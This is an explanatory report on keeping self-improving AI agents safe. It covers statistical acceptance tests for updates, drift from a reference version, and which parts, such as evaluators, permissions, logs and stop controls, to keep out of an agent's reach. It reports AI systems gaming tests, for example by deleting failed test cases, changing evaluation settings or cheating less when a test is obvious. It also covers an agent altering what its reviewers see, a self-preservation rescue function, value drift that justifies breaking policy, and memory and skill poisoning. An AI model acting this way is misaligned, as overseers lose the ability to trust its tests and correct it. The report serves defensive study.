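The 5% limit in PACE applies to each proposal, not to the whole run. Cursor's loop evaluates a new version every five hours, so it would make about 1,750 decisions a year. If none of the proposals were a real improvement, a 5% error rate would let about 88 through. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would pass 50% after 14 decisions, or about three days.

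An operator can instead set a limit δ on the chance of ever making a mistake and spend it gradually. One schedule allows decision number k an error rate of

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when added, and the total after K decisions is δ · (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which never exceeds δ. The table shows the results with δ = 5% and one decision every five hours, for a test that must rule out a rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 2%. The numbers of cases are rough, especially for the smallest error rates.

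| Decision | When | Allowed chance of error | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First day | 1 in 40 | 2,100 |
| 10 | Two days | 1 in 2,200 | 4,700 |
| 100 | Three weeks | 1 in 202,000 | 7,700 |
| 1,752 | One year | 1 in 61 million | 11,400 |

The allowed error shrinks by a factor of more than a million, while the number of cases grows only about fivefold. But if every decision needs fresh cases, the year's tests would use nearly 18 million, far more than anyone could write by hand.

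### Statistical Gödel Machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence and an error budget. A September 2026 revision added new experiments.

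The system can use any data to screen proposed updates. Once it has chosen one, it freezes the new version, the current version, the scoring method and the method for drawing test cases. It then deducts αₖ from the budget before it sees any results. It compares the two versions on newly drawn cases and adopts the new one only if the evidence meets the standard for that αₖ. A failed or interrupted test still uses its αₖ, so the system can't repeat a test without using more of the budget.

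Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever adopting an update that doesn't improve the agent is then at most δ, no matter how many decisions follow. The proof requires each test to remain valid regardless of what led to the choice of update, which fresh random cases can ensure. It also assumes that no update can alter the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the budget. A further result, that the agent probably never gets worse, requires the scoring method and the mix of cases to stay the same, so the shop would have to reconsider that result whenever it changed its refund policy.

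This safety requires much more testing. In a numerical experiment with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a rule that relied on a quick screening adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% compared with 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A proper test with a fixed 5% error rate for each decision did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the shrinking error budget had no benefit in this experiment.

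In four simulations, the budget reduced mistakes from between 3% and 4% of runs under the fixed rate to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were updates with no effect, not harmful ones. The agents also ended up performing worse in all four simulations, because a stricter test rejects more good updates. A modest improvement tested on at most 512 cases had a 28.7% chance of being accepted at an error rate of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the rate allowed for the tenth decision. Even the best possible test of that size could not have raised that chance above 14.6%.

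Some guarantees would block every update. Wei and colleagues derive a rule that draws m fresh cases for each round and accepts an update only if

measured change in error rate + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m) < 0

T is the number of rounds and K is the number of candidates in each. With 1,752 rounds, one candidate per round, δ = 5% and 1,800 cases, the square root is about 0.108, so the new version's error rate would have to be almost 11 percentage points lower than the old one's. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of cases can't improve by that much, so no update could pass on safety cases alone. The rule is this strict because it doesn't take into account that unsafe behaviour is rare.

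### Allowing a few bad updates

In November 2026, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, proposed a looser target. Their method, TRUST, tolerates some mistakes as long as they remain a small share of the accepted updates:

E[ unacceptable updates accepted / max(updates accepted, 1) ] ≤ q

E again stands for the average, here over possible runs. One mistake among ten accepted updates is a smaller share than one among two, so TRUST can relax its standard as it accepts more updates. A language model also reviews each proposal before the test and can give promising ones a larger part of the error budget. The guarantee holds even if its reviews are inaccurate.

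Gao, Qi and Cui compared several rules on two language models and three benchmarks, two for question answering and one for programming. They repeated each 30-round run five times. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

| Rule | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
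| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

The Statistical Gödel Machine in the table accepted only three updates in all its runs, and a second variant accepted none. TRUST rejected about six in seven real improvements. It gained the most on average because it rarely lost what it had gained, but the greedy rule did better than TRUST in two of the six combinations.

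The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more, and it does not count smaller losses. A 10-point margin would be useless for the refund agent's forbidden payments, because a one-point rise doubles their rate.

### Slow drift and the reference version

Even with a small margin, harmful changes can add up over many updates. Suppose the agent starts out making forbidden payments in 1% of cases, and each of twenty updates raises that share by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting the first increase with 80% probability would take about 128,000 cases per version. With 1,800 cases, the shop has only about a 9% chance of detecting it, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. The shop would accept nearly all the updates, and after twenty of them the agent would make forbidden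 payments in 3% of cases.

Comparing the agent with the reference version makes the total rise of two points easy to detect. About 600 cases per version give an 80% chance of detecting it, and 1,800 give more than 99%. The KL penalty needs a fixed reference model for the same reason.

Medical researchers call a similar decline "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues point out that it can affect prediction software whose updates are allowed to be slightly worse than an approved version.

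The shop still needs the comparison with the current agent, because it shows which update caused a sudden change. The shop also has to keep the reference version's test cases up to date. If the refund period changes from 30 days to 45, some of the reference version's previously correct answers become wrong.

### Harms that the cases miss

If the agent makes no forbidden payments in 1,800 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, at the 95% confidence level. At 500 cases a day, that would be nearly one forbidden payment a day. This limit applies only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The skill for late returns might pass every refund test and still lead the agent to reveal a customer's address, if no test case includes a request for one.

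As with the KL penalty, an average can hide harm to a small group, so the shop needs a separate result for each important group of cases, such as claims from bereaved customers.

Fresh test cases are hard to obtain, so operators often reuse them. The results of earlier tests then influence later proposals, and the agent can become better at those particular cases without becoming better at its work. Keeping the cases secret does not solve this, because each decision about whether to accept an update reveals something about them. TRUST requires stronger evidence when it is likely to draw a case it has used before. In one experiment, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 23% without this correction to zero with a strong one. However, TRUST's guarantee assumes that the correction is large enough to cover the actual bias from reuse, and Gao and colleagues give no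 way to determine the right size from data.

Updates that are safe alone can also be harmful together. Suppose one skill lets the refund agent change a customer's bank details when the customer gives an order number. Another lets it pay refunds to the bank details on file without asking again. Each could pass a test on its own, but together they could let a stranger with an order number redirect a refund. The shop should therefore test the whole agent with its existing memory and skills, as Wei and colleagues recommend. It can't test every combination the agent might later retrieve, because 50 skills already form 1,225 pairs.

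The automatic grader can also be wrong. If it misjudges each version's unsafe rate by up to half a point, it could completely hide a rise of one point. Adding more cases would reduce chance variation but would not correct a consistent grading error.

### Models that suspect a test

An acceptance test is reliable only if the agent treats test cases as it would treat real customers. Recent models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave differently as a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

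These tentative results come from a single task, but they show how an acceptance test could overstate an improvement. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1. With the line, the difference was 46 points, so an obvious test would have doubled the apparent improvement.

Anthropic looks for such effects inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal evidence suggested the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went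 from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make an agent look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. An agent that misunderstands a test may therefore fail it for reasons that have little to do with how it would behave in real use.

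Monitoring an agent after release can catch some of what a test misses, but it is becoming less dependable too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

If the old and new versions react to a test in the same way, some of the distortion may cancel out when the shop compares them. This protection disappears if the update changes how well the agent recognises tests. The agent could learn to recognise them from the acceptance test if the test conversations enter its memory or training data. The shop should therefore delete everything the copies write during a test. It can also make the cases more realistic by basing them on past conversations with the personal details changed. A capable model might still recognise a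 test by noticing that none of its refunds reaches a bank account.

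## Which parts to keep out of the agent's reach

An acceptance test protects the refund agent only while the agent can't change the test. The same is true of the labels on its notes, its payment limit and the control that stops it. The shop therefore has to decide which parts of the agent may change through experience.

### Safeguards as something to optimise

Lin and colleagues make the main argument for keeping safeguards out of the agent's reach. A self-evolving system keeps the changes that raise its score. If it can also change a safeguard, it can raise its score by weakening that safeguard. They call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because the system doing the optimising is also the one being optimised.

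Suppose the refund agent passes 90 of its 100 test cases and has permission to edit the test set. A good new skill might fix three of the failures and bring the score to 93%. Deleting the ten failed cases brings it to 100%, so a rule that keeps the highest-scoring change will keep the deletion. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. It may describe the ten cases as outdated, and one or two may really be.

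Lin and colleagues judge that no effective defence exists at any stage of the update process once an agent can redesign its own structure. This judgment comes from their reading of the literature rather than from measurement, and it applies to agents with no fixed parts. But there are already real examples of the underlying problem. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation changed evaluation settings. In September, the security company Irregular reported agents retraining their own models.

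### Theory of self-modification

The Gödel machine's proofs that a change is useful rely on a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. A change to the scoring rule itself can look good or bad depending on whether the old or new rule is used to judge it. Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of cases correctly and considers replacing its score with one that always reads 100%, after which its real performance would fall to 60%. The change is a 30-point loss by the old score but a 10-point gain by the new one. An agent that uses its current goals to evaluate the future has a reason to keep those goals unchanged, but that reason doesn't apply to a training process that simply follows the recorded reward.

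*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) cites 2011 work by Orseau and Ring that documented failures in self-modifying agents, including reward hacking and agents that terminate themselves. It also cites Goertzel's 2024 proposal for "metagoals", which would keep an agent's goals stable or moderate how they change.

Wang and colleagues ask whether an agent that keeps changing itself can still learn from examples. They use the standard of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that a learner given enough random cases very probably finds a rule nearly as accurate as the best one available to it, whatever the cases are like. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this ability if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of the whole set of rules it could ever reach. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest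 number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way.

They illustrate the problem with polynomials, and their example can be adapted to refunds. Suppose the agent pays a refund whenever a polynomial in the number of days since purchase is positive. The shop's real policy is to pay up to 30 days after purchase, which a straight line can represent. But with 20 past cases of different ages, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of decisions, even ones made by coin toss. An agent that judges itself by its fit to past cases will keep raising the degree until it matches them all, and that perfect record won't be evidence that it will treat the next customer correctly.

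Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. An update must improve results on separate validation cases by a set margin and keep the capacity of everything the agent can reach below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Capping each version separately is not enough, because an agent that follows one fixed rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, but if it can swap that rule for any other, the capacity of everything it can reach is unlimited.

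Any real computer meets the condition in principle, because its memory is finite, but the resulting limit can be too large to help. Hermes's notes file, for example, holds 2,200 characters. If each position can hold about 100 different characters, the shop would need roughly two million random cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured error rate is within five percentage points of the true one for every possible file. At 500 cases a day, that would take 11 years. A fresh test of one chosen update needs far fewer cases, because its error estimate has to be accurate only for that update.

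The theorem also assumes that cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution. That stops being true for the refund agent once customers tell each other that it pays late claims. And the theorem is about accuracy, not safety, so an agent that learns reliably from customers' ratings will learn to do what they like, whether or not it is safe.

### Three strengths of freezing

An operator can limit changes to a part of the agent in three ways.

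- **Fixed in service.** Nothing changes the part while the version is in use. The developer can replace it only by releasing a new version and testing the whole agent again.
- **Changed by people.** Authorised people can change the part at any time. The agent may suggest a change but has no means of making it.
- **Bounded learning.** Experience can change the part, but only within bounds that experience can't move, such as a maximum size, a minimum amount of evidence or a maximum distance from the reference version.

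The agent's own experience still changes a part under bounded learning, so that part is not frozen. An instruction in the prompt not to edit a file provides none of the three, since the agent can ignore or forget it. The limit has to come from access rights that the agent doesn't control.

### OpenETA and Ouroboros

Two systems published in August 2026 differ greatly in what they keep out of the agent's reach. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenETA, an agent that operates a robot arm. A language model plans the task and requests one physical action at a time, and separate software checks each request before carrying it out. The agent may propose new skills, but these are only written guidance, so every movement must still go through the fixed tools. It can't rewrite the tools, controllers or safety rules. It also can't declare its own success, because the software accepts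 a reward only if it comes with a record that matches the current run.

A proposed skill takes effect only after passing four gates:

1. A program checks it against the fixed rules.
2. A reviewer accepts it, working in a separate context from the one in which the model wrote it.
3. The agent repeats the original task successfully with the new skill.
4. A comparison on other tasks finds a gain and no new safety problem.

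Across five exploratory studies in simulation, no proposal passed all four checks. In one study, the agent succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts with playbooks drawn from successful runs and in 4 of 30 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, neither the original agent nor the one with the new skill could repeat the earlier success in three attempts, so the final comparison never took place.

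Chen and colleagues fairly describe this as a result about control, not improvement. The gates kept out skills that had no demonstrated benefit, but the studies don't show that the gates would let in a good one. In the main evaluation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 100 runs on this group of tasks, so an update that doubled that rate would still fail most single replays. Part of the gates' apparent drawback therefore comes from the agent's unreliability.

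*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, letting the agent rewrite its own core code, including its tools, prompts and the program that runs its tasks. Several language models review each change. The system takes a digital fingerprint of the code before and after the review, so the agent can't swap in different code once the reviewers have seen it.

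The owner chooses one of three modes. "Light" blocks all changes to the agent's code. "Advanced" allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent. "Pro" allows changes to those files too, after review. A written constitution always stays in the agent's input, and its core principles can't be deleted. The spending limit and the stop command remain outside the agent in every mode.

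The longest public deployment, an agent called Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people. It made 1,085 changes to itself, 94.2% of them without a human author. Users could complain or suggest features, but the agent decided what to change. For example, when people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and fixed it.

Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of Ouroboros's attempted changes. This suggests that the review has some effect, but not that it catches the dangerous changes, since nobody counted the harmful ones that got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots, and that a cheaper setting skips the review of how a change affects the whole codebase. Ouroboros also did very well on several benchmarks, but self-modification was switched off during those runs,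 so the scores are not evidence that it can safely modify itself while deployed.

The two systems do different work, and nobody has compared them on the same tasks. OpenETA's boundary looks more suitable for the shop, because a refund agent doesn't need to rewrite its own program. Ouroboros suits an owner who is a developer and can read the changes, though few people could keep up with seven a day.

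### The weights and the evaluator

The reason to keep the weights fixed during deployment is that a safety report then still describes the model in use. Several experiments made models less safe by training them on data that contained nothing harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that safety training and ability sit in the same weights, with nothing separating them. An operator therefore can't freeze the safety weights and train the rest. Methods that protect selected weights reduce the damage but do not create a separate safe region.

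Freezing the weights also preserves any safety fault in the model until the next release, and until then the operator can only work around it with instructions or a filter. Freezing also limits what the agent can learn to do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani and Arike, cites Steven Byrnes's argument that open-ended learning, such as inventing whole new fields, would require changing the weights and not just the model's input.

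The post suggests that companies compromise by keeping freely learning agents mostly in-house and regularly releasing snapshots that have passed a full evaluation. In the shop's case, each snapshot would stay unchanged while in use, and only the developer could replace it. According to the post, competition would probably strain this arrangement if openly available agents that update their own weights turn out to be much more capable.

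Freezing an agent's weights doesn't prevent drift through memory, because many of the agents that became less safe after harmless work had unchanged weights. Freezing the weights also protects the agent only if it keeps using the same model. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent free to choose its own model provider could switch to one that refuses less, and its users would see no difference. The shop should therefore keep the choice of model out of the agent's reach, along with the weights.

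Wei and colleagues separate the evaluator's provisional checks from its final assessment. An agent may revise its own checklists and critics, but not the scoring, the verification of outcomes or the records that determine the result. Statistical Gödel Machines depend on the same separation.

Freezing the evaluator during deployment would be too strict, however. Cursor had to change Composer's reward twice after the model learned to exploit it, and waiting for the next major release would have prolonged the problem. People should be able to change the evaluator, preferably those whose own results don't depend on the agent's score. Wei and colleagues also warn that protecting an assessment does not stop an agent from exploiting the assessment's flaws. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions, even though it had no access to its reward model.

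### Memory rules and permissions

The rules for writing memory determine what the agent may save, what label each item gets and which items need approval. If the agent could edit these rules, one bad lesson could lead it to accept many more. For example, after a few customers give useful corrections, it might decide to trust everything customers say about the refund policy. In the comparison of Hermes and OpenClaw, the two agents ran on the same model but one was far easier to poison, which suggests that such rules matter a lot.

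Fixed rules can also make the agent save the wrong things, and its experience is the best evidence of which notes prove useful. The shop can therefore let experience affect how highly a note ranks in a search, while only the operator can change the labels and the approval rules.

Permissions need a stricter separation, because an agent that learns new skills will keep finding uses for new powers. Wei and colleagues write that creating capabilities "must not confer authority". If the refund agent writes a skill for changing customers' bank details, it still needs permission to change them. The system that holds the details should check that permission each time, whatever the skill contains.

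A skill could list the permissions it needs. If the agent lacks one, the request goes to the person responsible for the system it covers, who can grant it for one task or a short period. Wei and colleagues recommend setting such time limits and giving each agent only the access it needs. Time limits also counter what Lin and colleagues call the capability ratchet, in which a risky tool stays in the library because it proves useful in each round of selection. When the tool's permission expires, somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

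The main drawback is delay, since a customer may have to wait overnight for an employee to approve a legitimate change. The evidence for strict permission limits is also mostly indirect. The OpenClaw field study showed the harm that agents with broad access can do, but it did not test narrower permissions.

### Filters that learn cautiously

Freezing safety filters and monitors prevents an agent from weakening them, which would benefit an agent rewarded for finishing tasks. But a fixed filter goes out of date, and its developer can't know every organisation's rules in advance. For example, whether a colleague may see a client's insurance details depends on that colleague's job. A filter that applies the wrong rule will either leak private data or block ordinary work every day.

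*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the filter's model fixed and gives the filter a memory that is updated cautiously. When users report mistakes, another model turns the reports into general rules, such as "sharing public information is acceptable." Where similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA adds narrower local rules. It gives the filter a general rule only once there is enough evidence for it.

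To measure the evidence, LiSA counts s reports that support a rule and c that contradict it. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability, the lowest 5% point of the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

With no contradictions, this equals 0.05 to the power 1/(s + 1). One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule normally needs five supporting reports before it has any effect, or about seven if there is one contradiction. A plain success rate would be 100% after one supporting report, so it would not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-tested rule.

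Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The filter received feedback only on its own mistakes, and in some runs the researchers randomly reversed some of it. The table shows macro-F1, which balances wrongly allowed and wrongly refused requests; a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correct feedback | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
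|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, adapted from ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When 20% of the feedback was reversed, removing the evidence threshold lowered LiSA's score to 0.854. When the feedback was correct, the threshold had little effect on the average score, and the local rules contributed more than the threshold did.

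Kim and colleagues did not test a deliberate attack, which is harder to withstand than random errors. The threshold applies to the number of reports, so five false reports from one person could be enough to meet it. The local rules have no threshold. They appear wherever a group of similar cases contains at least one of each answer, so a single false report next to a genuine one might create a rule.

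The fixed model doesn't guarantee a minimum level of protection either, because it decides alone only when no stored rule applies. Otherwise it reads the learned rules first, and they can lead it to allow something it would have refused. LiSA offers separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, but the simulations were not a useful test of them. The shop could go further and let experience add refusals and correct harmless mistakes, but allow only the people responsible for safety to change the thresholds and a short list of prohibited actions.

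### Values, reflection and shared memory

An agent's stated values and standing instructions affect everything it does, so even a small change to them can matter widely. Planted entries in the files that hold them made OpenClaw more harmful, and freezing those files would have prevented this. But freezing such files would also have prevented the Moltbook agents from making the edits that left them harder to attack.

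The forum post on continual learning gives the fullest argument about how values might change. It describes three routes.

The most direct is training on the job. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward bad conduct before release, but a deployed agent learns to do well at whatever work it gets. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours. The model that learned to help a student disguise AI-written homework is an early example of an agent responding to a poor incentive in deployment.

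The next route is reflection. An agent pursuing a complicated goal has to question some of its subgoals, and it may go on to question the goals above them. This could happen when its values conflict, when a new situation leaves people's wishes unclear, or when the agent changes its mind about something basic, such as what consciousness is. It might then replace several values with a simpler one that seems to cover them all, a process the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization.

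For instance, the refund agent is told to be kind to customers and to follow the policy. After many cases where the two conflict, it might conclude that both rules exist for the customer's benefit, and save that as a principle. From then on, it would have a reason to break the policy whenever doing so would help a customer. A model without memory could reach the same conclusion, but would lose it at the end of the conversation.

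The remaining route is shared memory, since one agent's new principle can reach the rest if all the shop's agents read the same notes. The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a motive to pass them on. Some AI personas have already spread between chats, but that relied on people sharing prompts that bring them back. Stored text is easier to copy directly than changed weights are, which is a disadvantage of text, though text usually compares favourably with weights.

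These routes are arguments about what could happen, supported by analogies and a few early cases. The post presents no experiment in which a deployed agent changed its values by reflecting, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all.

Reflection can also improve values. People have extended moral concern to animals partly by reasoning about principles they already held. An agent that never questioned its instructions could not tell anyone that two of them conflict. In its constitution for Claude, which the post quotes, Anthropic invites reflection and asks to hear about disagreements. Learning during deployment also produces written memories that people can monitor, and it lets developers correct a new kind of mistake soon after it appears. An honest agent can explain its actions better if it remembers them.

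The agent can therefore be free to question its values without being able to change them alone. The refund agent could report that kindness conflicts with the policy and suggest a new rule. The manager would decide whether to adopt it, and the developer would decide on deeper values. However, a good suggestion may wait a long time or be wrongly rejected. Some changes will also happen without any edit to the written text, because an agent can gradually come to interpret its constitution differently. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends more work on character training because it might make a model's values harder to override. It also recommends making text-based learning good enough to replace riskier kinds.

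### Logs and the stop control

The logs and the stop control are the clearest candidates for keeping fixed while the agent is deployed, because learning could improve them very little. If the agent could edit its log, an investigator could not rely on the log to find out why a refund went wrong. If the agent had to process a stop command itself, a fault in the agent could also disable the command. In Ouroboros, a separate supervisor program reads the stop command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. For robots, Wei and colleagues also recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the editable parts.

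Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown, which is reassuring, but the evidence comes from a single deployment. They did see a related mechanism, a rescue function built earlier, activate after nearly all of an unsaved working copy was deleted and before the operator reset the system. Saving work is useful, but a system that gets better at preserving itself could eventually interfere with people trying to replace it. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that such functions can be allowed to evolve as long as the supervisor keeps the power to halt the agent.

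The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk to privacy. Logs of refund cases contain names, addresses and complaints, so a few authorised employees need to be able to delete personal data, preferably leaving a record that they did so.

### Facts, preferences and task skills

The agent should be able to update its facts, preferences and skills from experience, because freezing them would remove most of the benefit of learning. Each can have its own limits. The agent may learn for itself that the courier's website is down on Sundays, but the shop sets the refund period, so the agent should always read it from the policy file. A customer can decide how the agent addresses them, but not how much evidence a claim needs.

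Skills need an acceptance test, and keeping them local at first is safer. Wei and colleagues warn that a workaround from one team can spread to others with different permissions or data. The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the refund agent.

| Part | How it may change | Who may change it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed in service | The developer, through a new release | Slower learning; faults remain until the next release |
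| Reward and evaluator | Changed by people | Staff who don't depend on the score | Errors last until someone notices |
| Rules for writing memory | Changed by people | The operator | The agent may save the wrong things |
| Permissions and credentials | Changed by people | Whoever is responsible for the system concerned | Delay and approval work |
| Safety filters and monitors | Bounded learning, with a frozen list of prohibitions | User reports within the bounds; safety staff for the bounds and the list | False reports can mislead the filter |
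| Stated values and instructions | Changed by people | The developer for values, the manager for instructions | Good suggestions may wait |
| Logs and stop control | Fixed in service | The developer; named staff may delete personal data | Storage and privacy |
| Facts and preferences | Bounded learning | The agent; users for their own preferences | Mistakes can persist |
| Task skills | Bounded learning | The agent, after an acceptance test | Testing effort |

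Freezing a part protects it only if the agent also can't change what that part depends on. Hope's reviews of its own code kept failing because the code was too long for the reviewing model, so the agent rewrote the program that selects which code to send it. The repair was sensible and passed review, but the agent had changed what its later reviewers would see. The shop could make the same mistake by freezing its test cases but leaving the program that loads them in a folder the agent can edit.

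## Re-testing and undoing updates after they take effect

Even when the refund agent can't change its weights, values or permissions, it keeps writing notes and skills. Any of these can pass an acceptance test and still turn out to be wrong. The shop therefore has to keep testing the agent after release, and it needs a way to undo an update along with anything the agent has since built on it.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

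A safety evaluation describes an agent as it was when tested. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant gives evaluators only limited help with exploiting known software weaknesses. After release, it learns from security researchers who discuss such weaknesses for legitimate reasons. Six months later, it has learned much more about exploiting them, though nobody intended this, and the evaluation no longer describes it accurately.

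A developer that releases numbered versions can test each one, but an agent that changes after every conversation has no obvious point at which to be re-tested. If it causes harm, investigators may also struggle to tell whether the fault came from its original training, what it learned later, or both.

Memory is particularly hard to reproduce in a test. Developers can run a fixed model through thousands of automated scenarios before release, and they could give it an invented memory as large as a real one. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the chains of cause and effect in a real memory are much harder to imitate. For example, the refund agent might develop a skill from one note about a courier, the skill might change which complaints it resolves successfully, and those complaints might produce more notes. Building up an equivalent memory before release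 would take months.

Operators can instead copy the real memory at regular intervals and test the copy. This is expensive, and in the shop's case it puts customers' personal details into a test system. Companies may prefer to test without a realistic memory and hope that the results carry over. The forum post offers cautious optimism that they will for agents that learn only through text and within narrow limits. However, a single note was enough to make the agent careless in the payment experiment in *The Memory Trap*, which suggests more caution.

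### Drift limits, logs and re-tests

The Initiative proposes limiting how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state, with an automatic re-test if it goes further. It also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned, ongoing certification, and checks of the model's internal mechanisms. It considers none of these fully developed.

Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure the distance, which they call boundary drift:

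BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

A₀ is the reference version and Aₜ is the current agent. The function b lists an agent's decisions on a fixed set of safety cases, and d is a distance measure chosen in advance. Suppose the shop uses 200 cases and sets d to the share of decisions that changed. If the agent now pays five claims it used to decline and declines five it used to pay, its payment rate is the same, but its boundary drift is 5%. The measure doesn't show whether the agent got worse, so somebody has to read those ten cases. The shop also needs to know how much the reference version's decisions vary when it repeats the same cases.

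The shop could run a full re-test once a month, whenever drift passes 3%, and after any change to the agent's model, tools or permissions. A monthly test alone could miss a sudden collapse like the simulated service agent's. The drift measure could also miss it if none of the 200 cases tested the behaviour that changed.

Parts of this already exist. Cursor's evaluation of each five-hour version was a scheduled re-test. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves during training, but it doesn't trigger a re-test. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a product from the memory company Zep that logs every decision to verify, admit or share a skill. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several assistants and found that users of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude Code can inspect and delete memories. The documented controls rarely show where a memory came from or let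 users undo an action it influenced.

Checks of internal mechanisms are the least developed. Developers would check whether the internal features that produce refusals are still intact, rather than test whether the model refuses a sample of harmful requests. The Initiative suggests that if researchers had identified, say, 50 such features, a program could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps find damage before the behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through continued training. Such checks would also reveal little about an agent whose weights are unchanged but whose notes are misleading.

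### Removing a note and what came from it

To undo a stored update, the operator has to find the bad item, everything derived from it and any copies in other agents' memories. Deleting only the original may achieve little. In *SkillJack* (2026), an agent's skill library contained skills derived from poisoned records of earlier tasks, and the agent selected a harmful skill in 10 of 25 test tasks. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still did so in 8. The test was small and measured which skill the agent chose, not actual damage, but the result is unsurprising because the derived skills were still in the library.

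*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough procedure. The system records a link whenever it uses one item to produce another. When an item turns out to be bad, the system follows the links and immediately withdraws everything they reach. It then tries to rebuild the withdrawn items from sources that are still valid. A rebuilt item returns to service only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

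After a deletion, correction or change of tools, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the record of links is complete, but it also loses knowledge. After deletions in a tool-use benchmark, it restored only 22.4% of the items it had classified as repairable. In a second benchmark it restored 5.1%, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

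Incomplete records quickly make the procedure less reliable. If the system records each link with 90% probability, it has only a 59% chance of tracing a skill five steps from the original note. Some memory products make even the first deletion difficult. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, notes that Cognee's public interface did not reveal the identifiers of individual records, so an outside program could not delete just one.

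Zep's product applies a similar rule to skills, according to the vendor's own description. When a person deletes a source record, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and the system schedules a repair. The description covers only skills that cite the record.

Copies can also cause a problem to persist after its source is removed. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that wrote new skills after reading a library containing planted ones. The researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more rounds, replacing half the library each time. With Qwen3, the share of tasks in which the agent copied the planted pattern rose to 68%, slightly more than when the planted skills stayed in place. With two other models, the problem disappeared immediately.

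The researchers explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics:

ρ = c · q · φ

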